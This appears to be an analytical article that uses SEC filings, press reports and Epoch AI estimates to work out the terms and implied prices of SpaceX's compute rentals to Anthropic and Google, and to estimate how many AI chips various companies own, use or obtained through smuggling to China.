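Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take all of Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. The announcement gave no price, term or exit clause. All three became public two weeks later in SpaceX's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares to the public.

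Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and its successor, Colossus II, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2026). The fee was lower in May and June, while SpaceX brought the capacity online. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

According to the same passage, SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II. This links a particular model to a particular site, which is more than most owners publish about their own use. The passage does not give the number of chips or the length of the run.

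xAI never had a share offering of its own. Its accounts became public because SpaceX acquired it with effect from 2 February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) folds xAI's earlier results into those of SpaceX.

*SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes a revised S-1 that put Anthropic's share at about 325,000 GPUs, along with processors, storage and networking. That is about 100,000 more GPUs than Anthropic had announced. The difference presumably comes from Colossus II, which Anthropic's first announcement did not mention.

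The filings give the number of GPUs that SpaceX rented out, but only press reports give a total for its fleet. Subtracting Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs and the 110,000 that Google agreed to rent in June from the reported total of 500,000 to 550,000 leaves 65,000 to 115,000 for SpaceX itself. This estimate is unreliable because SpaceX was adding chips at Colossus II throughout this period, so the total was out of date by the time the contracts took effect.

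### Why the contracts themselves stayed private

Investors saw a summary of the Anthropic agreements but not the full text. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements as exhibits. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the exchange and compares it with later filings from both companies.

US rules let a company keep contracts private if it made them in the ordinary course of business. There are exceptions, including one for contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX replied on 1 June that this exception did not apply, for two reasons:

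1. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models, because AI compute was scarce.
2. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice without penalty, which SpaceX considered incompatible with substantial dependence.

The first argument was plausible, since SpaceX signed a contract with Google four days later. The second is harder to reconcile with SpaceX's description of the deal to investors as a monthly fee lasting three years. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the full-term total in its headline, although a 90-day exit makes most of that total optional.

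Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had given yet another description of the contract's term. On 28 May he wrote on X that it was "a 180 day lease" with 90 days' notice after that, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He added that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

According to the final prospectus of 12 June, neither company could give notice during the first three months, which partly reconciles these accounts. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the deal's minimum length. The prospectus is still the better source, because its issuer is legally liable for false statements in it and had lawyers check the wording.

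A filing can be incomplete even though the company is legally liable for its contents. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the S-1 put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and that SpaceX removed the figure before publication. SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in less than a month, according to the article's calculations.

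That conclusion seems wrong, because the deleted figure of $2.7 million per megawatt can hardly include the chips. It probably covers only the building, power supply and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion, which over roughly 300 megawatts is about $43 million per megawatt, or sixteen times as much. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's whole payment would take more than ten months to cover the cost of Colossus 1 alone. The deletion still matters because it removed one of the few construction costs that an owner had put in writing.

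### Google's contract and its price per GPU-hour

SpaceX disclosed its contract with Google on 5 June, the day the two companies signed it, in a supplement to its share-offering documents. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30.4 billion over 33 months, for access to about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. The capacity is due to arrive by the end of September at a reduced fee.

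Dividing the fee by the number of GPUs and the 730 hours in an average month gives an implied price:

$920,000,000 ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.50 per GPU-hour

This price covers whole working servers and their network, not just GPUs. The filing, as quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026), lists "CPUs, memory, and other related components" as part of the capacity. Google also pays for every hour of the month, so if its GPUs are busy only half the time, each busy hour costs $23 per GPU.

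The same calculation for Anthropic's June terms gives about $5.30 per GPU-hour ($1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730)). Google therefore appears to pay more than twice as much per GPU, most likely because it gets different chips. Much of Anthropic's capacity consists of older chips at Colossus 1.

Differences in chip mix could explain part of the price gap. If Anthropic's June contract covers the 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1 plus about 95,000 Blackwells at Colossus II, and all of Google's GPUs are Blackwells, Anthropic would be paying about $3.30 per H100e-hour and Google about $4.60. That would narrow the gap from a factor of more than two to about 1.4. SpaceX has not published the mix of chips, so these adjusted prices are only illustrative.

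Both prices are well above the $1.30 an hour that an H100 cost on a three-year rental in August 2025. Rents have risen since then, but the short exit clauses probably also explain some of the difference, because a tenant who can leave after a few months should expect to pay more than one who commits for three years.

Google's exit clause is slightly stricter than the one Anthropic got in June. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, either party may give 90 days' notice of termination after 31 December 2026. If SpaceX had failed to deliver the GPUs by 30 September, Google could have ended the contract or accepted fewer of them. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) also reports the right to terminate over late delivery.

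The earliest either company could ordinarily end the deal is therefore around the end of March 2027. By then Google would have paid six monthly fees, or about $5.5 billion. The remaining roughly $25 billion of the headline total depends on both companies continuing the deal.

Google's description of the deal also suggests a short-term arrangement. A spokesperson called the contract "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for business AI agents, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. Google also owned about 5% of SpaceX, which was a week away from selling shares to the public, so it stood to gain from an announcement that made SpaceX look more valuable. The contract is therefore an imperfect measure of what the GPUs were worth to a tenant, even if Google had a use for them.

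The filings do not show that the GPUs SpaceX rented out were idle beforehand, although Fortune (2026) described the capacity as "unused". SpaceX may have stopped some of its own less valuable work to make room, or rented out new GPUs before using them itself. Musk's remark about wanting the capacity back suggests he expected SpaceX to have uses for it.

### Customer B and Anthropic's own filing

SpaceX's filings disclosed less about its tenants after the share offering. Its second-quarter report, published on 4 August, attributed 19.5% of revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* took the customer to be Anthropic. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but not to name that customer.

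The report also described the contract terms more vaguely. It said customers could give notice after an initial period of "a number of months", whereas the June prospectus had specified three. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the new wording could mean either three months or a longer period.

In the third quarter, Customer B's share rose to 34.5% of $14.6 billion, or about $5.03 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives the AI division's revenue as $7.6 billion, so Customer B provided about two thirds of it, assuming it bought nothing else from SpaceX.

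A careful reader could have seen that the deal had changed, because Customer B had paid a third more than the $3.75 billion due for three months at Anthropic's original fee. But the reader would have had to guess that Customer B was Anthropic, since no SpaceX filing after the June prospectus had named the company. Bloomberg reported the connection on 29 October.

Anthropic disclosed the new terms in its own S-1, filed on 26 October. It had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX between May and October. Anthropic put the total at up to $120.5 billion, over terms extending into 2029. The monthly fee would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. That is about 2.5 times the fee in the June prospectus.

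The exit terms had also changed. The 90-day clause remained, but neither company could use it until the initial period ended, in January or March 2027 depending on the agreement.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Google, June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million | About $3.1 billion |
| GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 | – |
| Implied fee per GPU-hour | About $5.30 | About $11.50 | – |
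| Full term ends | May 2029 | June 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | End of March 2027 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

The larger fee of $3.1 billion a month would cover about 800,000 GPUs if Anthropic paid the June price for all of them, but only about 550,000 if it paid Google's price for the additional capacity. The true number could lie outside this range, because newer chips cost more and the companies may have renegotiated the original price.

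IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) gave the figure in its headline as "up to" $120.5 billion, but the firm part is much smaller. Even if SpaceX had charged the full rate from the start of October, the fees until the end of May 2027 would come to about $25 billion, roughly a fifth of the total.

Because these contracts can be ended at short notice, a list of tenants may also not stay accurate for long. In the summer of 2027, the chips at Colossus 1 could be serving Anthropic, another company or SpaceX itself, and SpaceX might not have to disclose which. Between the June prospectus and the end of October, SpaceX filed ten current reports, which companies use to announce major events. Only one announced a major new contract, its agreement to merge with Cursor.

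An acquisition can also shift the division between owner and partner use. Scott lists Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, among SpaceX's compute customers, along with Reflection AI. By October SpaceX had bought Cursor, so the work Cursor runs on SpaceX's chips changed from partner use to SpaceX's own use, although no chip has moved and the programs may be the same.

### Musk's warning about wasted GPUs

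On 23 November 2026 the New York Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had told staff that SpaceX was falling behind its rivals in AI (summarised in Faisal 2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). He reportedly said that the money each chip earned mattered more than its models' benchmark scores, and that companies that failed to cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

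Musk also reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Two days after the Times article, Udinmwen reported a related warning from Musk that engineers could be fired for "wasting GPUs".

At the two contract prices in the June filings, an owner that left 1,000 GPUs idle for a day would give up between $126,000 and $275,000 in rent. SpaceX would lose that money only if it could find a tenant for those GPUs, but it had told the SEC that it could do so easily.

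The warning is evidence that Musk thought the problem was serious. It does not show how much waste there was, whether MFU was still 11%, or whether it had ever been 11% at the sites SpaceX kept for itself.

Revenue per chip is a different goal from high utilisation. SpaceX earns the same fee from a GPU whether Anthropic runs it at 10% or 40% of its peak. Renting out a poorly used cluster therefore solves the owner's financial problem immediately, but the effect on useful output depends on the tenant's software. No filing shows whether Anthropic runs Colossus 1 more efficiently than xAI did.

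Some accounts of the November report are less accurate than the filings. Kitson (2026) writes in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* that Anthropic spends around $3.1 billion a month. According to Anthropic's S-1, the fee reaches that level only after the last delivery, which was due in December. In the third quarter, Customer B paid about $1.7 billion a month on average.

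Faisal gives Google's fee as roughly $800 million a month, compared with $920 million in the filing. The Times or its sources may have rounded, or Google may have taken fewer GPUs than planned, which the contract allowed if SpaceX delivered late. The filing is the better source for what the companies agreed, but it was five months old and could not show what SpaceX had delivered.

Faisal and TechRadar also state that compute rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. This was probably not yet true in the third quarter, when the whole AI division, which also earned money from Grok and Cursor, accounted for 52% of revenue. Once both tenants pay in full, their fees will come to about $12 billion a quarter. SpaceX's revenue from everyone except Customer B was about $9.5 billion in the third quarter, so rentals should then exceed half of revenue if the rest of the business does not grow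 too quickly.

### Finding a developer's contracts in other companies' filings

Before October 2026, Anthropic had no duty to publish its compute contracts, so outsiders had to look for them in its suppliers' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists several contracts besides the SpaceX agreements.

- TeraWulf, a data-centre company, disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028.
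- A financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Its debt of about $35 billion, of which the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, appears in pieces across the filings of four other companies.
- CoreWeave announced a contract, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in any of its SEC filings.

How important a contract is to the supplier largely determines whether it becomes visible. A lease that would be minor for Amazon can be a small data-centre company's most important contract. This method therefore finds deals with small, publicly traded suppliers more reliably than deals with hyperscalers, although hyperscalers own most of the chips.

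*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 discloses commitments to pay three hyperscalers at least $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it.

These contracts are good evidence of how much capacity Anthropic has reserved, but they don't show how much of it will be used. If anything, a company that must pay for chips either way has less reason to give them up when it doesn't need them, and more reason to find work for them, even work worth much less than the chips cost.

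Some of the announced capacity may also never be built. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion. Of this, $213.8 billion is in arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising money, finding a site or getting a permit. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. Several suppliers have yet to secure financing, so counting every signed contract as future chips could overstate capacity.

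The amended filing also shows that Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, probably about half of its total compute and infrastructure expense of $9.9 billion. Anthropic said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received $5.03 billion from Customer B in the same quarter, and the amounts match closely enough to support Bloomberg's identification. Working out who was paying whom under one of the largest computing contracts in the world required information from two share offerings, a customer table and a press report, plus some arithmetic.

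### Subletting and the tenant's workload

Even a complete set of contracts would show only who has the right to use the chips, not what they use them for. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* describes Anthropic's use of the SpaceX capacity as mainly inference. This is plausible because Anthropic is short of capacity at busy hours and there is reported trouble linking Colossus 1 to other sites. But the published terms cover capacity, price and notice, and Anthropic could move some of the GPUs to research at night, as DeepSeek does, without changing those terms.

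The tenant may also pass the capacity on, as Microsoft does with chips it rents from neoclouds. Similarly, Google rents GPUs from SpaceX, runs its own models on them and sells the results to businesses, so the demand comes from companies that have no contract with SpaceX.

An AI developer that rents more servers than it needs has good reason to sublet the surplus too, especially if it has to pay for them anyway. It also has reason to do so quietly, because investors might infer that demand for its models was weaker than forecast, and suppliers might insist on tougher terms in the next contract. A small sublease would not normally be important enough for either company to describe in a filing.

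When a developer sublets compute, the owner's books still show a cluster fully rented to that developer, and the developer's books show a large compute expense. Both are correct, but an analyst who used either to estimate the developer's research capacity would include chips that another company was using. If that company also disclosed the capacity, the analyst might count the same chips twice.

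Adding up the compute that each company reports as available to it would count some chips more than once, because the largest companies rent from one another. Google rents its own chips to Anthropic and rents GPUs from SpaceX because it is short of capacity for its business customers. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which Google partly owns.

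## Counting chips, owners and users from sales records

Chip makers' revenue covers all the AI chips they sell, including those whose buyers disclose nothing. Epoch AI uses this revenue to estimate how many chips were sold, then converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e) and divides them among owners. It also estimates how much of the total each of the main AI developers uses. It estimates that companies had bought about 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025.

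Each step adds uncertainty, which Epoch AI handles with Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as the average price of a chip, from a range that the researchers consider plausible, then calculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times. The middle result becomes the estimate, and the central 90% of results become the interval. The interval reflects only the uncertainties that the researchers thought to include. If the estimate of Nvidia's total sales is too high, the figures for most owners will also be too high, so the ranking of two companies may be fairly certain even if their intervals overlap.

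### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip types using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each part by an estimated average price:

number of chips = revenue from that type ÷ average price

For example, Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, in spring 2025. At an average price of about $11,400, that is roughly 400,000 chips. Plausible average prices range from $10,000 to $13,000, which would put the count between 354,000 and 460,000. Each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, so 400,000 of them amount to about 60,000 H100e.

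Other prices are harder to determine. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some cover only the chip and others include a share of the server's cost.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that allow a rare check on this method. He said Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and six million of the newer Blackwells outside China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the comparable number is three million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total number of chips is only 2% too low, but its total computing power is about 7% too low because it undercounts Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100e. These errors are small for an estimate built from revenue and press reports of prices.

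The evidence for other chip makers is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which helps design them and manages their production. To count them, Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue, then estimates the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, but not all of it came from Google. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had also begun to ship a chip for OpenAI.

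Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its Amazon estimates mainly on the company's own statement about its Trainium2 chips, and its Huawei estimates mainly on outside analysts. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Trainium. In most of its intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

In the last quarter of 2025, the five largest chip makers shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia accounted for 2.96 million of these and Google for 976,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Shipments have grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e.

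New capacity per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued from 4.5 million H100e per quarter in late 2025, companies bought about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, which would bring the total to about 42 million. This extrapolation could be too high, because Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of July.

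H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips, so Epoch AI has developed a separate index of how well chips run trained models. By this index, capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, but the group it counts changes. In most statements it refers to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it referred to "hyperscalers", which also includes Meta.

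Epoch AI divides this revenue among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's capital spending. The analysts' figures imply that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which is implausible because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

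Large buyers also get discounts, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. If they make up half the market and pay 5–10% less than everyone else, they get about 3–6% more chips per dollar than they would at the average price.

Two smaller owners, xAI and CoreWeave, have better evidence available. The xAI figure comes from the known capacity of its data centres. CoreWeave has disclosed both its GPU count and its power capacity. During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. This is close to the power an H100 uses, including its share of the power for other equipment, so nearly all of the new chips were probably H100s or the similar H200s.

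| Owner | H100e bought by the end of 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1.0 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | About 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | About 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese buyers, official channels | About 1.1 million | 6% |
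| Other | About 3.4 million | 17% |

The five hyperscalers together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In a newsletter, Epoch AI instead put their share at "about two-thirds", up from roughly 60%. The gap doesn't come from different definitions of a hyperscaler, because both sets of figures cover the same five companies and use the same dataset. It also can't come from a change in ownership during 2025, because the early 2024 figures differ too. The most likely explanation is loose rounding or a revision of the data. The table supports 71%, since the five companies' holdings add up to about 14.3 million of 20.2 million H100e.

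Assigning chips to owners became harder in 2026. Until then, Epoch AI could attribute every TPU to Google, because Google was the only buyer. Outside investors have since begun to pay for TPUs that Anthropic will use.

### Chips sold but not yet running

Chip makers book revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The chips may then wait for assembly, shipping, installation or a power connection. Epoch AI assumes this deployment lag is usually between half a quarter and two quarters.

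If every chip took one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025, equal to everything sold by the end of September. Epoch AI calculates that with a lag of two quarters, the figure would be about 12 million. These lags would leave 4 to 8 million H100e, or 20–40% of everything sold, not yet running. The share is so large because sales are growing fast, and more than a fifth of all capacity sold since 2022 was sold in the last three months of 2025. Operators' utilisation figures don't include these chips, because operators measure only what they have installed.

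The lag differs between companies and over time. By late 2025 CoreWeave had apparently cut its lag to about five weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 781,000 of its 852,000 H100e in operation, with about 8% not yet running. In early 2025, however, overheating in Nvidia's new GB200 racks reportedly delayed many installations by months.

Applying the same lag to every chip can also give a misleading total. Suppose two thirds of chips start running a year after they are sold and the rest start immediately. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e to 20 million. Assuming a one-year lag for every chip would put the working stock at the end of 2025 at 6.7 million, but the true figure would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips sold that year would already be running.

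### How 1.9 gigawatts becomes 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI has not published how many chips it uses, but it has disclosed the power capacity of its fleet, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure as follows.

1. It decides what the power figure covers. OpenAI most likely meant IT power, which servers and network equipment draw, but there may be a 10% chance that it meant the whole building, including cooling. In that case the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After adjustments for this, for rounding and for possible errors, the median is 1,950 megawatts.
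2. It estimates the mix of chips. OpenAI tends to keep its chips for several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity it added each year has the same mix as Nvidia's sales shortly before.
3. It converts power to computing capacity. An H100 with its share of other IT equipment draws about 1,453 watts, so a megawatt supports about 690 H100e. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system draws 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports about 1,210.
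4. It adds up the results. OpenAI's estimated mix works out at about 890 H100e per megawatt:

1,950 megawatts × 890 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The capacity estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. The same power would support about 1.34 million H100 equivalents (H100e) if all the chips were H100s and 2.36 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

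Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the estimated rate of spending at the end of the year by the price of a GPU-hour gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. The power method is probably more reliable because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, whereas annual spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

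### Estimates for the five developers

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five developers. They cover chips available for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100e, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
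| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's working stock if the deployment lag was one quarter.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all of its chips were in two data centres whose contents its parent company had described. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The estimate presumably rose because the current model includes a one-in-three chance that part of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running.

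The estimate for Anthropic depends on a guess by its rival OpenAI, whose memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but raising the assumed share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

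Google DeepMind's interval is wide mainly because Google doesn't publish the laboratory's share of its chips. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owns and assumes that 69% were in operation. Because Google's cloud business got about half of its AI compute, Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately, at 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

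5.0 million × 69% × 46% ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are educated guesses. For the cloud estimate, Epoch AI thinks businesses' use of Gemini needed less than a million H100e, because Google had fewer business customers for AI than OpenAI or Anthropic. For the internal estimate, one clue is the accounting item "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research and cost $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year. Because Google's own TPUs cost it much less than rented Nvidia chips, DeepMind may have had about a million H100e for research alone.

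SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, because if the cloud business gets half, only a tenth is left for search, advertising, consumer use of Gemini and everything else. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%, and the number of Google's chips in operation is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7. Together, these uncertainties make the high estimate of DeepMind's compute 2.5 times the low one, so DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI or considerably less.

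Meta's interval is even wider in relative terms. Its frontier laboratory got an estimated 52% of the company's working chips, with a range of 33% to 81%. Meta said that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, but this doesn't narrow the range much. For example, if 70% of the spending went on AI and 51% on the core business, the 30% not spent on AI would all count as core business, leaving 21% of the total for recommender systems. That is only 30% of Meta's AI spending, so its laboratory could get the other 70%.

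Meta had also begun to rent chips, and CoreWeave's filings help set an upper limit on how many. In early 2026 only two customers each provided more than a tenth of CoreWeave's revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta must therefore have been paying CoreWeave less than about $800 million a year, at most about a third of the full rate under their contract.

All these figures are now almost a year old. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic was spending on compute at about six times its reported 2025 rate by the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but SpaceX rented some of that capacity to Anthropic, leaving at most about 1.1 million there for SpaceX's own laboratory.

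### Who owns the rest

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the ownership data in *How to Catch a GPU* to ask how much capacity could escape an international agreement on AI. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners, and that another 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to others. The numbers are right, but they are in H100 equivalents (H100e), not chips, so the number of physical chips without a named owner could be quite different.

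Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, but this is true only for outsiders relying on public data. Nvidia and its distributors presumably know who bought many of these chips, and most of the owners probably have nothing to hide. Epoch AI lists several kinds of such owners.

- Neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are probably the largest group. CoreWeave has its own row in the table, but there are dozens of others.
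- State-backed projects outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", provided about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of them, and many of those companies are themselves neoclouds.
- Businesses buy chips to run their own models. Epoch AI notes that Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.
- National laboratories and other research organisations use large clusters for both AI and conventional scientific computing.

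The "other" category also includes trading firms, though their clusters are comparatively small. XTX Markets has about 25,000 A100s and H100s, less than 1% of the category. Jane Street has 4,032 GPUs, which would equal about 10,000 H100e, or 0.3%, if they are Blackwells.

Nobody has published a full breakdown. Epoch AI suggests that neoclouds may own most of the remaining Nvidia chips, but CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that makes this less likely, which is that CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 own less than 0.85 million H100e, or less than a quarter of the category. Neoclouds could then be the majority only if very small firms, or firms in other parts of the world, have a lot of capacity.

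The size of the "other" category is uncertain because Epoch AI calculates it by subtracting everyone else's chips from the total. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 60% of this to hyperscalers. If the true share were 65%, the "other" category would be smaller by about 650,000 H100e, or almost a fifth.

### Chips smuggled to China

Some of the chips in the "other" category are in China, in breach of American export controls. Smugglers mostly obtain them through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, so the chip makers record ordinary sales to other buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a fifth of the "other" category, and the top of the interval nearly half.

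Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. One starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing outside China. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost nine tenths of this:

- US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly states that about $510 million of these reached China.
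- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Where the other 50,000 went has not been established.

Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. The researchers think about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, but consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

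The other estimate starts from the black market inside China. Reporters have found between 70 and 100 sellers. Some handle a few dozen chips a month and others handle thousands. Multiplying the number of sellers by a typical volume, and adding chips that bypass them, gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

Combining the two produces a narrower interval than either has alone. That would be justified if their errors were independent, but several brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and both rely heavily on press reports. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

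Other estimates are compatible but not independent. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). A ChinaTalk analyst extended their work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100e in total, while Epoch AI used part of their method for its black-market estimate. An approach that starts from demand would be a better check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces one in a companion article, which works backwards from the computing that China's models need.

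All these estimates exclude chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent, which American rules generally allow.

### Location, condition and use

Sales records rarely show where a chip ended up, and the owner's nationality is a poor guide to its location because American hyperscalers also build data centres abroad. Customs records help to show which country chips went to. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's 10% is nearly double the share that Chinese companies bought through official channels, but it covers a different period and measures where chips are, not who owns them.

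Epoch AI also doesn't subtract broken or retired chips from its totals. The error is probably small so far, because the stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it would remain even if every older chip had been scrapped. The error will matter more if sales growth slows and the chips bought during the boom begin to wear out.

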